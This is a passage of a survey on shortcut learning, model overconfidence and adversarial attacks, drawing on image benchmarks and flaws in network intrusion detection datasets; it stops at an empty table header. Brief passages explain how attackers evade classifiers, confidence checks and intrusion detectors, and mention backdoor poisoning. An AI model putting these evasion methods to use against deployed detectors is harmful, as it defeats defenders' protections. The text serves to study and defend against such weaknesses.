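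Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats. A network trained on these pictures classified 100% of similarly altered test pictures correctly, but only 43.2% of the originals. They attribute this to the frequency of the brightness cue. But brightness is also much simpler than the shape of an animal, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of simplicity. In the artificial datasets of Shah and colleagues, every example contained every feature, so their results show that simplicity can be enough to make a network rely on a feature, even without any difference in frequency.

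In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) consider a feature's strength instead of just its frequency. Strength increases with both the size of the feature and the number of examples that contain it. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified model of very wide networks with two features whose learning is linked.

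Starvation can also produce a small margin. In one experiment, two crescent-shaped groups of points were separated by a gap of only 0.1 along one axis. A network with 500 hidden neurons learned a nearly straight boundary through the gap, close to the points, and was very confident in its answers. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that no straight line could separate them, the same network learned a curved boundary that fitted both groups better.

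Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large scores instead of large weights. The network can then no longer reduce its errors to nearly zero using one feature, so the other features continue to receive some gradient. They tested it on classifying hair colour in CelebA, where blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. With ordinary training, the network correctly classified 94.6% of all test images but only 40.4% of those from the worst-classified group. With the penalty, the figures were 91.6% and 83.2%.

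In a test with coloured digits, a network trained with the penalty still learned that colour predicted the label, but it also learned the shapes and could use them when the colours were misleading. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty using the test conditions, which real users could not do.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 30.1% to 67.7%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The true gain may be smaller, because small scores can make PGD less effective when there are many classes, and the evaluation did not include a stronger attack.

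### When an attacker can use a shortcut

A shortcut helps an attacker only if the attacker can change the cue easily and without defeating the purpose of the attack.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a shortcut learned from a training set of 4,038 restaurant reviews. All the positive reviews mention the ambiance and none of the negative ones do, so a model trained on them learns to treat the mention as a sign of praise. If a website used this model to filter out hostile reviews, someone could get a complaint past the filter by adding a remark about the ambiance.

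Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, using cues such as a metal token on the scan, and inferred the risk of pneumonia from that hospital's usual rate. The detector did badly on scans from new hospitals. A patient has no practical way to change the token, but someone who can edit the image files could, so whether an attacker can exploit a shortcut depends on their access as well as on the cue.

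The third condition can protect a system even when the cue is easy to change. Suppose a detector of counterfeit goods relies on low prices. It will wrongly flag genuine goods during a sale, but a counterfeiter who raises prices to avoid detection will lose the customers who came for the low prices.

Attackers can sometimes find a useful cue without gradients. In a mimicry attack, Xiong and colleagues explain, the attacker adds or removes features according to how common they are in the class to be imitated. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can also plant a cue that meets all three conditions, as in backdoor poisoning. Shortcuts are also common in network security data, and *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) often traces them to how or where the data were collected.

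### Removing shortcuts does not remove small-perturbation attacks

Shortcuts do not appear to cause most adversarial vulnerability. Removing them does not necessarily make a model much harder to attack, because the dataset can still contain fragile features. If shortcuts were the main cause, adversarial training should also reduce a model's reliance on them, but Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that it often increases that reliance.

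They explain this with a linear model in which some features determine the output and others only correlate with it. Suppose the model puts a weight of 1 on a feature that determines the output, and a shortcut feature nearly always has the same value. Splitting the weight equally between the two gives nearly the same predictions. An L2 attack of size ε can change the output by at most ε times the length of the weight vector, which the split reduces from 1 to 0.71. For an L1 attack, the maximum change is ε times the largest weight, which falls from 1 to 0.5. Splitting the weight therefore makes the model harder to attack, but less accurate when the correlation no longer holds.

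Under an L∞ limit, the effect of an attack depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which stays at 1. The shortcut helps against this attack only if its values are larger than those of the real feature, because a smaller weight then contributes the same amount to the output.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained image networks on ImageNet-9, which places objects on new backgrounds. They measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own. Accuracy fell more than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks trained against L2 attacks and five of the ten trained against L∞ attacks. One network trained against strong L2 attacks lost 18.9% of its original accuracy, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

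They also used Waterbirds, in which 95% of training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. They retrained only the last layer of each network on these images. Misleading backgrounds again hurt all ten L2-trained networks and six of the ten L∞-trained networks more than the ordinary ones.

A shortcut can even make a model more accurate under adversarial attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red for five classes and green for the other five, and varied how reliably the tint matched the class. Networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate under attack, as long as the tint was as reliable in the test images as in training. They call the experiment contrived, but it shows that shortcuts do not always increase vulnerability.

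The two kinds of robustness do not always conflict. In the crescent example, a network that used both directions had a larger margin and depended less on either direction alone.

### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

A large pretrained model has already learned many features, so it might be less likely to rely on only the simplest cue when trained on a narrow dataset. Shah and colleagues tested this idea on a small scale by training a network on complex features, then continuing on data that also contained a simple one. The network kept some of its reliance on the complex features but also began to use the simple one.

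Work from 2025 and 2026 finds that large models still learn shortcuts during fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset. The restaurant reviews are a deliberately extreme case, because the researchers removed every counterexample. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same problem in datasets curated for a useful task. Fine-tuning cannot separate the task from incidental properties of the examples, and the model may reproduce these properties on inputs unlike any in the dataset. The paper aims to keep fine-tuning from making the model newly reliant on such a property, without deleting the property from the model, since it may have legitimate uses.

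Training language models to resist attacks can also teach them shortcuts. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) cites evidence that models trained this way respond to the position of text or to trigger words, and reports worse failures in multi-step agents.

Some shortcuts are present before fine-tuning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) attributes them to selection bias in the pretraining data, which the model carries into later tasks. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes removing selected neurons from a single layer during fine-tuning, on the assumption that shortcuts depend on particular neurons.

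*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures on 124 misleading patterns, and found that even the best models of the time often relied on them. The researchers chose these patterns for the test, so the result does not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Fine-tuning on synthetic counterexamples helped even with patterns that were not in the fine-tuning data, so the models had learned something more general than a list of exceptions. But fine-tuning also lowered their overall performance, possibly because the same cues often lead to the right answer in ordinary pictures.

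## Overconfidence and its relation to successful attacks

A network that relies on one cue can be very confident close to its decision boundary, as in the experiment with two crescents. Whether such confidence is justified depends on how often the answers are right. A model is calibrated on a set of inputs if its accuracy at each level of confidence equals that level. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

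Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this ideal. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition*, give the usual formula. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, then computes

ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in bin / N) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model makes ten predictions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%. Three of the first five are correct, and four of the second five. Accuracy is therefore 60% in the first group and 80% in the second, so confidence differs from accuracy by 30 and 20 points. Each group contains half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25%. Average confidence is 75% and overall accuracy is 70%, so on average the model is overconfident by only 5 points. ECE counts both overconfidence and underconfidence,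 so a high value alone does not show which is present.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not show that a model is useful. Sarkar (2026), in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, trained small networks on artificial data with ten classes and an imbalance ratio of 30. On a balanced test set, the network trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss was right only 16% of the time, but its ECE was small because it gave all ten classes nearly equal probabilities.

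### Confidence that is right for one set of inputs

In the earlier pair of bell curves, the common class is centred on −2 and the rare class on 2, with 100 times as many common examples. At an input of 0.5, the rare curve is 7.4 times as high as the common one. The probability of the common class there would be 1/(1 + 7.4), or 12%, if the classes were equally frequent, but at the training frequencies it is 100/(100 + 7.4), or 93%.

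A model that answers "common" with 93% confidence for an input at 0.5 is calibrated on data like its training data, where 93% of inputs at 0.5 are common. If an attacker submits only rare inputs, that answer is always wrong. About 7% of rare inputs lie below 0.5 and get the answer "common" with at least 93% confidence. An attacker who can move each input by 0.5 can raise that share to 16%. A claim about whether a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which inputs it covers.

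### Three sources of overconfidence

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, rewards higher confidence even after a network classifies every training example correctly, because the network can still lower the loss by enlarging its scores. Raising the probability of the correct class from 99% to 99.9% cuts an example's loss from 0.010 to 0.001, and the loss reaches zero only when the correct class's score is infinitely far above the others. Larger scores also make the network more confident in its wrong answers on new inputs.

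*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports results for networks trained with weight decay, which limits this growth. The CIFAR-10 network was still overconfident on test images, with an average confidence of 94.9% and an accuracy of 91.1%. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 75.1% and 68.0%.

Label smoothing stops training from pushing scores toward infinity by setting the target for the correct class to 1 − ε instead of 1. With K classes, the loss is then lowest when the correct class's score leads each of the others by log((K − 1)(1 − ε)/ε), which is 4.4 for ten classes and ε = 0.1. Zhong and colleagues smooth common classes more than rare ones, because networks give common classes larger weight vectors and probabilities closer to 100%. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, their full method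 had an ECE of 4.8%, compared with 22.5% for a similar method without this smoothing. Accuracy was also higher, at 47.0% compared with 44.2%.

Imbalance also causes overconfidence. Chen and Su (2023), in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, trained networks on CIFAR-10-LT and measured their ECE on several test sets, before and after temperature scaling. This standard correction divides all scores by one number, the temperature T, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out examples. In the earlier example of a traffic detector with scores of 3, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 84% to 63% without changing the answer, "benign".

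| Test images | ECE at ratio 10 | After scaling | ECE at ratio 100 | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | 8.4% | 2.2% | 21.8% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set | 13.8% | 4.9% | 29.0% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-10.1 with artificial transformations | 48.3% | 32.8% | 58.2% | 43.0% |
| Photographs from Flickr | 19.7% | 8.2% | 29.2% | 15.3% |

Calibration error on the standard test set rose from 8.4% to 21.8% as the imbalance ratio rose from 10 to 100, although the training set also shrank, which may explain part of the increase. Temperature scaling corrected less of the error at the higher ratio because the held-out examples used to set the temperature were also long-tailed, so rare classes had little influence on it. Chen and Su gave more weight to atypical held-out examples of rare classes, using similar common classes to estimate the weights. This reduced the error left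 after temperature scaling from 12.2% to 9.8%.

Altering the images increased the error more than imbalance did. At an imbalance ratio of only 10, artificial transformations raised the error to 48.3%, and most of it remained after applying a temperature fitted on unaltered images. This failure occurred under changed conditions, without an attacker.

Calibration error also differs between classes. *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 11.5% for common classes, 18.3% for those in between and 36.8% for rare ones. The paper's method, which combines several networks and weights classes by their counts, lowered these to 6.4%, 11.1% and 16.7%.

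By contrast, both Zhong et al. and Chen and Su describe long-tailed models as most overconfident about common classes. This is compatible with Li and Zhang's description if they group images by true class, as they do for their accuracy figures. When a network confidently classifies a truck as an aeroplane, the mistake adds to the overconfidence measured for trucks if images are grouped by true class, but for aeroplanes if they are grouped by predicted class.

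Rebalancing does not reliably repair calibration. On ImageNet-LT, Zhong and colleagues found that retraining the last layer with equal numbers of examples from each class lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 13.7% to 9.0%. Li and Zhang tested a reweighted loss on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images with a natural imbalance ratio of about 60. The reweighted loss raised accuracy on rare classes from 38.5% to 44.0%, but it also raised the ECE from 24.3% to 27.8%.

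### Confidence far from the data

The third source of overconfidence is distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that for almost any input x, a ReLU network's confidence on the scaled input αx approaches 100% as α grows. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class's score is a linear function of the input. Once α is large enough, αx stays in one region. Each score then changes at a constant rate as α increases, so the gap between the fastest-rising score and the others keeps growing.

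If there are two classes and the gap between their scores grows by 0.1 for each unit of α, confidence is 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in the same region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Temperature scaling does not prevent the effect, because dividing the scores by T only means that α must be T times as large to reach the same confidence.

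Hein and colleagues also measured how much they had to scale up images of random noise before a network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10.

The theorem applies only where inputs can grow without limit, but colour values are bounded. Most of the enlarged noise images were outside the valid range, but when the researchers moved them back into it, the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. Someone who may submit any image can therefore get confident answers to meaningless inputs.

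Most evasion attacks, however, stay close to a real input. Changing each colour value in a photograph by 8/255 moves it much less than the distances in the theorem, so the theorem does not explain why networks misclassify the altered photograph. The theorem is more relevant to features with no natural upper limit, such as the duration of a network connection.

### Changing the confidence without changing the answers

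Overconfidence does not itself seem to make models easy to fool, because reducing it with temperature scaling does not make attacks fail more often. As in the earlier rescaling experiments, temperature scaling changes a model's confidence but none of its answers, so every altered input that fooled the model before still does. At an imbalance ratio of 10, it removed about three quarters of the calibration error that Chen and Su measured on the standard test set, without making the networks any harder to fool.

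Network design can lower confidence without making a model robust. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinarily trained versions of the same designs. Two of the designs produced unusually low confidence on CIFAR-10 with or without adversarial training. One normalises the features and the last layer's weights, and the other combines three networks. Their confidence was too low on correct answers and not much lower on wrong ones.

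Unlike temperature scaling, correcting for class frequencies can change which class scores highest. In the bell-curve example, subtracting log 100 from the common class's score lowers that class's probability at 0.5 from 93% to 12%, and the answer changes to "rare". That extra log 100 had caused both the overconfidence and the errors on rare inputs, so removing it reduces both.

Language models can also state their confidence in words, and this may not match their internal scores. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested several ways of asking for it. One, designed to improve calibration, made the models much less overconfident, but attacks then caused more errors and larger changes in confidence. For GPT-4, attacks increased the calibration error in most cases. These calibration results cover only GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, which are old by the standards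 of late 2026, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

### Systems that act on confidence

A model's confidence matters more when other decisions depend on it. A hospital might have a doctor review every scan that a model classifies with less than 90% confidence, and a security system might raise an alarm on uncertain inputs. To avoid these checks, an attacker has to make the model both wrong and confident.

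Hein and colleagues tested how well a confidence threshold screens out attacked images. They set the threshold so that 95% of unaltered test images passed, then attacked the images with PGD. For ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, every attacked image passed, and for MNIST 99.2% did. The attacks were strong; on CIFAR-10, for example, they could change each colour value by up to a tenth of its range, about three times the usual limit.

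On CIFAR-10, attacked images nearly always received higher confidence than unaltered ones. Flagging suspiciously high confidence might catch this particular attack, but an attacker who knew about the check could stop as soon as the confidence looked normal.

Rescaling can affect a check with a fixed confidence threshold. In the two-class model with a score difference of 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, 90% confidence requires a difference of at least 2.2, so an attacker has to push an input 0.44 past the boundary. If all coefficients are 20 times smaller, the attacker has to push it 8.8 past the boundary.

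This protection is limited because the smaller coefficients also lower the confidence of unaltered inputs. An unaltered input at a distance of 4 from the boundary now gets a confidence of only 73%, so it also goes to a human reviewer. If the defender lowers the threshold until as many unaltered inputs pass as before, the attacker again needs to go only 0.44 past the boundary. This is because, with two classes, rescaling doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, and a threshold set this way depends only on that ranking. To make the check more effective, a defender has to lower the confidence of wrong answers relative to right ones.

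### Training for low confidence on unfamiliar inputs

One way to do this is to show the network inputs that belong to no class and train it to give all classes equal probability. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images, a method they call CEDA. In a stronger version, ACET, they first alter each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, changing each colour value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the minimum possible confidence is 10%.

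| Input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-10 test images after an attack | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

CEDA fixed overconfidence on noise but not on altered noise, so its added training examples helped only with inputs of the same kind. ACET fixed overconfidence on both without increasing the error on ordinary test images. Neither method lowered confidence on CIFAR-100 images, which resemble the training images much more than noise does.

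ACET also made the confidence check more effective, although its training included no attacked photographs. The share of attacked images that passed fell from 100% to 59% for CIFAR-10 and to 28% for SVHN, but only to 97.5% for CIFAR-100. These figures measure only how many attacked images pass the check, so the network may not have classified more of them correctly. An attack aimed at high confidence in one wrong class might get more images past the check.

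### The confidence of adversarially trained models

The bell curves show why adversarial training lowers confidence. With equally common classes, a model trained against shifts of 0.5 learns a score difference of 3x instead of 4x. At an unaltered input of 0.5, the correct probability for the class on the right is 88%, but the model assigns 82%. The model is underconfident on unaltered inputs because it is calibrated for attacked ones.

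Experiments on images show an effect in the same direction. Terzi, Susto and Chaudhari (2019) found in *Directional Adversarial Training for Cost Sensitive Deep Learning Classification Applications* that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network spread its probability over more classes than an ordinary one. In the comparison of 71 pairs, adversarially trained networks were consistently less confident in their wrong answers but not always better calibrated on unaltered images.

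That comparison defines overconfidence as average confidence in wrong answers, so even a calibrated model scores above zero. For example, a model that is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time scores 90%. The paper also reports an average ECE of 0.67 for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on unaltered images. Networks that are both accurate and very confident cannot have an ECE that high, so the confidence measurements are better evidence than the ECE values.

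Under a PGD attack, ordinary networks in this study were on average more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Adversarially trained networks were more confident in their right answers, so their confidence could help to detect errors. But under Square Attack, a black-box method not used in their training, their confidence scores detected errors about as poorly as those of ordinary networks.

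Lower confidence can also mean that a network has learned less. Terzi and colleagues adversarially trained a network to tell cats from dogs on data with about three examples of one class for every ten of the other. Its error on held-out images stayed at 50%, the same as guessing.

### Attacks on confidence itself

An attacker may want to change a model's confidence without changing its answer. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) alters images so that the network still classifies them correctly but with very little confidence. In one example, the confidence fell to 2.3%, which can be the highest score only if there are at least 44 classes. If people review every uncertain answer, such an attack can overwhelm them with unnecessary work. The paper adds these images to the training data as a defence.

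*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) tested attacks that raise confidence and attacks that lower it on 23 adversarially trained networks. It used a signed version of ECE, which distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. The networks tended to be underconfident, as expected from the bell-curve example, and this made them resistant to attacks that raise confidence. Underconfidence does not protect them against attacks that lower confidence further, so anyone designing a defence has to specify which kind of error would do harm.

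### Cause, symptom or neither

One way to test whether overconfidence contributes to an attack is to change the model's confidence while keeping every answer the same. If the attacker needs only a wrong answer, the success rate does not change, so overconfidence is not a cause. This applies to most robustness measurements in the literature, which count any wrong answer as a successful attack.

Overconfidence helps an attack succeed when a person or another program uses the model's confidence to decide whether to accept its answer. For example, a system might send a wrong answer to a reviewer if the model's confidence is 60% but accept it without review at 99%. Better calibration helps only if it separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly or corrects a threshold that someone set by taking the confidence scores at face value.

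In many other cases, overconfidence is a symptom of a problem that also makes the model vulnerable. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* cites a finding by Qin and colleagues that ordinary networks are badly calibrated on the inputs that are easiest to attack. An input close to the decision boundary is easy to push across it, but a network with large scores can still be very confident about that input. Skewed class frequencies likewise raise confidence in the common class and move the boundary towards the rare one. KataGo's near-certain win estimates in games it went on to lose were also a symptom, because lowering those estimates by a fixed proportion in every position would not have changed which moves it preferred.

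## Evidence from intrusion and malware detection datasets

Network intrusion detection is a demanding test of the causal claim because its training data are often imbalanced and narrow, and attackers want to evade detection.

Most detectors in this research read flow records instead of raw traffic. A flow record summarises the packets that pass between the same two addresses and ports, under the same protocol, within some time window. It is a row of numbers, such as the connection's duration and the bytes sent each way. CICFlowMeter, a widely used program, calculates about 80 such numbers for each flow. The record leaves out the content of the packets. Flood (2025) points out in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* that this makes some attacks hard to see, such as SQL injection, which hides database commands in the text sent to a website.

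Real traffic contains private information, and even experts struggle to tell which connections are malicious. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, surveyed 89 public datasets and found that most contain traffic from laboratory testbeds. Researchers set up a small network, often of virtual machines, run scripts that imitate ordinary users, launch attacks with known tools and record the traffic. They then label the flows, usually by the addresses and times of the attacks.

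Attacks in these datasets are both imbalanced and repetitive because of how attack tools generate traffic. SQL injection may need only one crafted request, while a password-guessing tool opens thousands of connections and a denial-of-service tool can open millions. Nearly all of these connections are alike because the tool repeats one action with one configuration. The number of flows in a class therefore reflects how much traffic a tool produces, not how many different attacks the researchers carried out. Attacks can also outnumber benign traffic, as in the Bot-IoT dataset, where they make up more than 99.9% of about 72 million flows.

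### KDD Cup 99 and its duplicates

KDD Cup 99, the oldest dataset still in wide use, comes from a simulated air force network of the late 1990s. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues (2009) counted its duplicate records in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*.

| Part of the dataset | Records | Distinct records | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, attacks | 3,925,650 | 262,178 | 93.3% |
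| Training, normal | 972,781 | 812,814 | 16.4% |
| Test, attacks | 250,436 | 29,378 | 88.3% |
| Test, normal | 60,591 | 47,911 | 20.9% |

Each distinct attack record appears an average of 15 times in the training set, and each distinct normal record 1.2 times. Attacks make up 80% of all training records but only 24% of the distinct ones, so the duplicates reverse the class imbalance. Two flooding attacks make up over 71% of the test set.

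Tavallaee and colleagues argue that the duplicates bias learning towards frequent records and keep a model from learning rare ones, including attacks in which an ordinary user gains full control of a machine. Such attacks usually do more harm than a flooding attack. The argument is plausible because each copy of a record adds to its weight in the average loss. But they did not train models with and without the duplicates to see how detection of the rare attacks changed.

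Seven kinds of classifier were each trained on three random samples of 50,000 records, and all 21 resulting models classified 98% of the training records and 87% of the test records correctly. Scores on such data make it hard to tell a good method from a poor one. Duplicates can also make a method look worse than it is. A support vector machine scored only 65% on the original test set, largely because it misclassified one of the most frequent records and lost points for every copy.

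To fix these problems, Tavallaee and colleagues made NSL-KDD. They deleted the duplicates, then sampled the remaining records so that hard ones were more likely to be chosen. Records that all 21 models had classified correctly made up 94% of the distinct training records, but only half of the NSL-KDD training set. Lower scores on NSL-KDD therefore reflect both the deliberate choice of harder records and the removal of duplicates, so they do not measure how much harm the duplicates did.

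### Design flaws in newer datasets

In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined seven later datasets by hand and found six recurring flaws. The examples in the table come from Flood's thesis, which includes the same work.

| Flaw | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | An attack repeats with hardly any variation | Every denial-of-service attack in CIC-IDS2017 requests the same web page |
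| Highly dependent features | A feature unrelated to the attack gives it away | Protocol and time-to-live separate attacks from benign traffic in UNSW-NB15 with 98% accuracy |
| Unclear ground truth | Background traffic carries an attack label | 55% of the working flows in ToN_IoT's denial-of-service class are ordinary name lookups |
| Wrong labels | The label contradicts the traffic | CIC-IDS2018 labels whole stages of an infiltration as benign |
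| Traffic collapse | The attack failed, leaving trivial traffic | Password guessing in CIC-IDS2018 targets a closed port |
| Artificial diversity | Network faults make identical attacks look different | Computers resent over 34% of packets in Bot-IoT, against a usual maximum of about 3% |

The first two flaws make a dataset narrow in ways that class counts don't show. Flood trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on one feature at a time. A single feature often separated an attack class from the benign traffic almost perfectly. For one flooding tool in CIC-IDS2018, that feature was the initial window size, the amount of data a computer offers to accept at the start of a connection. In CIC-IDS2017, which includes the same tool and feature, a forest trained on the feature identified none of the attack flows. The rule the forest learned depended more on how the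 researchers configured each testbed than on the attack.

Flood also gave a random forest only three summary numbers for each flow in the denial-of-service part of CIC-IDS2017. The forest reached 99.7% accuracy, the same as LUCID with its 100 features. Most of both models' errors were on failed connections, and after Flood removed these, the forest made no errors.

Repetition can make a model appear to have learned a rare class well. Flood re-ran a published method for recognising a new kind of attack from 100 examples. On UNSW-NB15, the method was about six percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network. But many flows in exploits, the supposedly new class, were practically identical to flows from other attack classes already used in training. After Flood removed the overlapping flows and the most suspicious features, the method reached 83.5%, while an ordinary network trained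 for longer reached 84.4%.

Near-perfect scores on intrusion detection datasets such as ToN_IoT and Bot-IoT are weak evidence of a good detector. El Mahdaouy and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, list recent systems with accuracies from 97% to nearly 100%. But the creators of ToN_IoT had already reached near-perfect results with a simple neural network, and the creators of Bot-IoT had reached a perfect score with a standard one. El Mahdaouy and colleagues report that performance falls substantially in tests on other datasets, on later traffic, or with realistic proportions of attacks. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022) reports that errors in CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018, from how the attacks were run to how the traffic was labelled, undermine the findings of many publications.

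### Cues that the laboratory left behind

Yan and colleagues noticed that botnet connections in CIC-IDS2017 often contain three consecutive packets of 60, 182 and 60 bytes. Flagging every flow with this sequence finds 88.6% of botnet flows (recall), and 93.3% of the flagged flows are botnet traffic (precision). The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two and the usual measure in this field, is about 91%. One lost packet can break the sequence, and an attacker who can pad a packet can break it deliberately.

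Their second example comes from CIC-DoH, a dataset of encrypted DNS lookups in which attackers hide other traffic. A neural network trained on 1% of the data reached an F1 of about 93%, with false alarms on 1% of benign flows. The remaining 99% of the data evidently added little to the score on unaltered traffic.

The fall in LUCID's score also happened on this dataset. Yan and colleagues trained the detector on benign traffic from one browser and malicious traffic from one tool, then tested it on another browser and two other tools. Its F1 of 94.9% looks like good generalisation. When they perturbed or removed the three incidental features, including the window size, F1 fell below 50% and the false alarm rate rose from 0.5% to more than 1%. Testing on a new browser and new attack tools had not exposed the problem because all the traffic still came from one laboratory.

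*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) audited a new dataset of 3.6 million flows from a network of small connected devices. The dataset has seven categories of attack. Excluding the one in which the attacker diverts other machines' traffic, 99.5% of attack flows came from a single computer. The dataset's creators also recorded each kind of attack in its own period, so the date alone is a strong clue to the kind of attack.

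Removing the computers' addresses hardly changed the results of the four models that Roy and Minu tested, so the models relied on them less than the 99.5% suggests. The recording times mattered much more. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, recognised 36% of the diverted flows from their traffic statistics alone and 99.5% when it also had the timestamps. A linear classifier gained nothing from the timestamps because it cannot single out separate periods on a calendar.

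Timestamps also affected CADE, a published method for detecting new kinds of attack. When Flood removed them from CIC-IDS2018, CADE's F1 for infiltration attacks dropped from nearly 100% to 5%. With corrected labels, however, F1 stayed above 99% with or without timestamps. A large drop after removing a cue may therefore be partly due to label errors that the cue had concealed.

### Rare attacks caught, common attacks missed

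If the number of training examples determined detection, the common attacks in Roy and Minu's data should be easier to detect than the rare ones. The table gives the recall of three models on recording sessions excluded from training. The models used only traffic statistics, such as volume and timing.

| Attack | Attack flows in the dataset | LightGBM | Neural network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
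| Denial of service | 593,576 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 94.0% |
| ARP spoofing (diverting local traffic) | 61,042 | 35.7% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Network scan | 51,155 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 91.9% |
| SQL injection | 33,814 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.8% |
| DNS beaconing (hidden signals in name lookups) | 1,611 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MQTT injection (false device messages) | 486 | 88.6% | 86.5% | 45.9% |
| Password guessing | 223 | 92.8% | 66.0% | 28.8% |

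LightGBM found 89% of the attacks in a class with 486 flows but 36% in one with 61,042. Similarity to benign traffic explains these results better than class size. In ARP spoofing, the attacker forwards other machines' messages, so most of the flows look like ordinary local communication. A DNS beacon is one small lookup that resembles more than a million benign lookups and other flows in the same recordings.

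Class frequencies still matter when two classes overlap almost completely, because even a moderate imbalance then makes "benign" the best prediction everywhere. Giving the beacons more weight would make the classifier flag huge numbers of normal lookups. El Mahdaouy and colleagues recommend examining many flows together, because the evidence for beaconing lies in its regular timing. Reweighting flow records can't recover that timing, because each record describes only one connection.

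Two features of the experiment weaken it as evidence against the imbalance explanation. The models only had to separate attacks from benign traffic, so they could detect a rare attack because it resembled a common one. Results also varied most between models on the two rarest classes. A random forest detected 98.4% of the password-guessing flows, the neural network 66.0% and the linear classifier 28.8%. Some of that variation may be due to chance, since all 223 flows come from only six recordings.

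Roy and Minu also compared two ways of dividing data into training and test sets. The usual way assigns flows at random, so flows from one recording land in both sets. The stricter way keeps each recording in one set. When the inputs included ports and protocol details but not addresses, LightGBM's recall was 79.7% with the stricter split and 93.7% with the random one. They attribute the difference to leakage, meaning the model had been trained on flows from the test recordings.

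Leakage is a doubtful explanation for at least part of the gain. With traffic statistics alone, recall rose from 89.3% to 94.5%. Weighting each attack's recall on unseen recordings, as given in the table, by the attack's number of flows gives 94.4%, so the mix of attacks in the test sets can account for this gain without any leakage. Precision fell from 86.8% to 73.4%, so random splitting made the detector look worse overall. The three stricter tests also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8 points in the average F1 of the two classes. Leakage is a serious risk in data this repetitive, but this comparison does not show how large its effect is.

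### Recollecting the data

Beltiukov and colleagues ran their own testbed, so they could change the training data. They trained four models on traffic from a university campus to distinguish password guessing from normal use of a web service, then tested them on traffic between commercial cloud servers. All four classified the campus traffic perfectly, but their F1 scores on the cloud traffic were 56% to 66%.

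A decision tree that imitated the models showed why they made errors in the cloud. The models relied almost entirely on whether a packet's time-to-live value was 63 or less. Because the campus network has a flat structure, nearly all its benign computers had the same value, so the models treated connections with other values as attacks. Most of the errors in the cloud were false alarms.

The researchers then collected data from a more varied set of computers. The models relied on another cue instead, the server's initial window size, and their scores in the cloud hardly improved. For the third dataset, the researchers slowed the guessing tool by making it open a new connection for each attempt, and they added more varied benign activity. These changes left no obvious shortcut.

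| Training data from the campus | F1 on the campus | F1 in the cloud | F1 in the cloud with oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|
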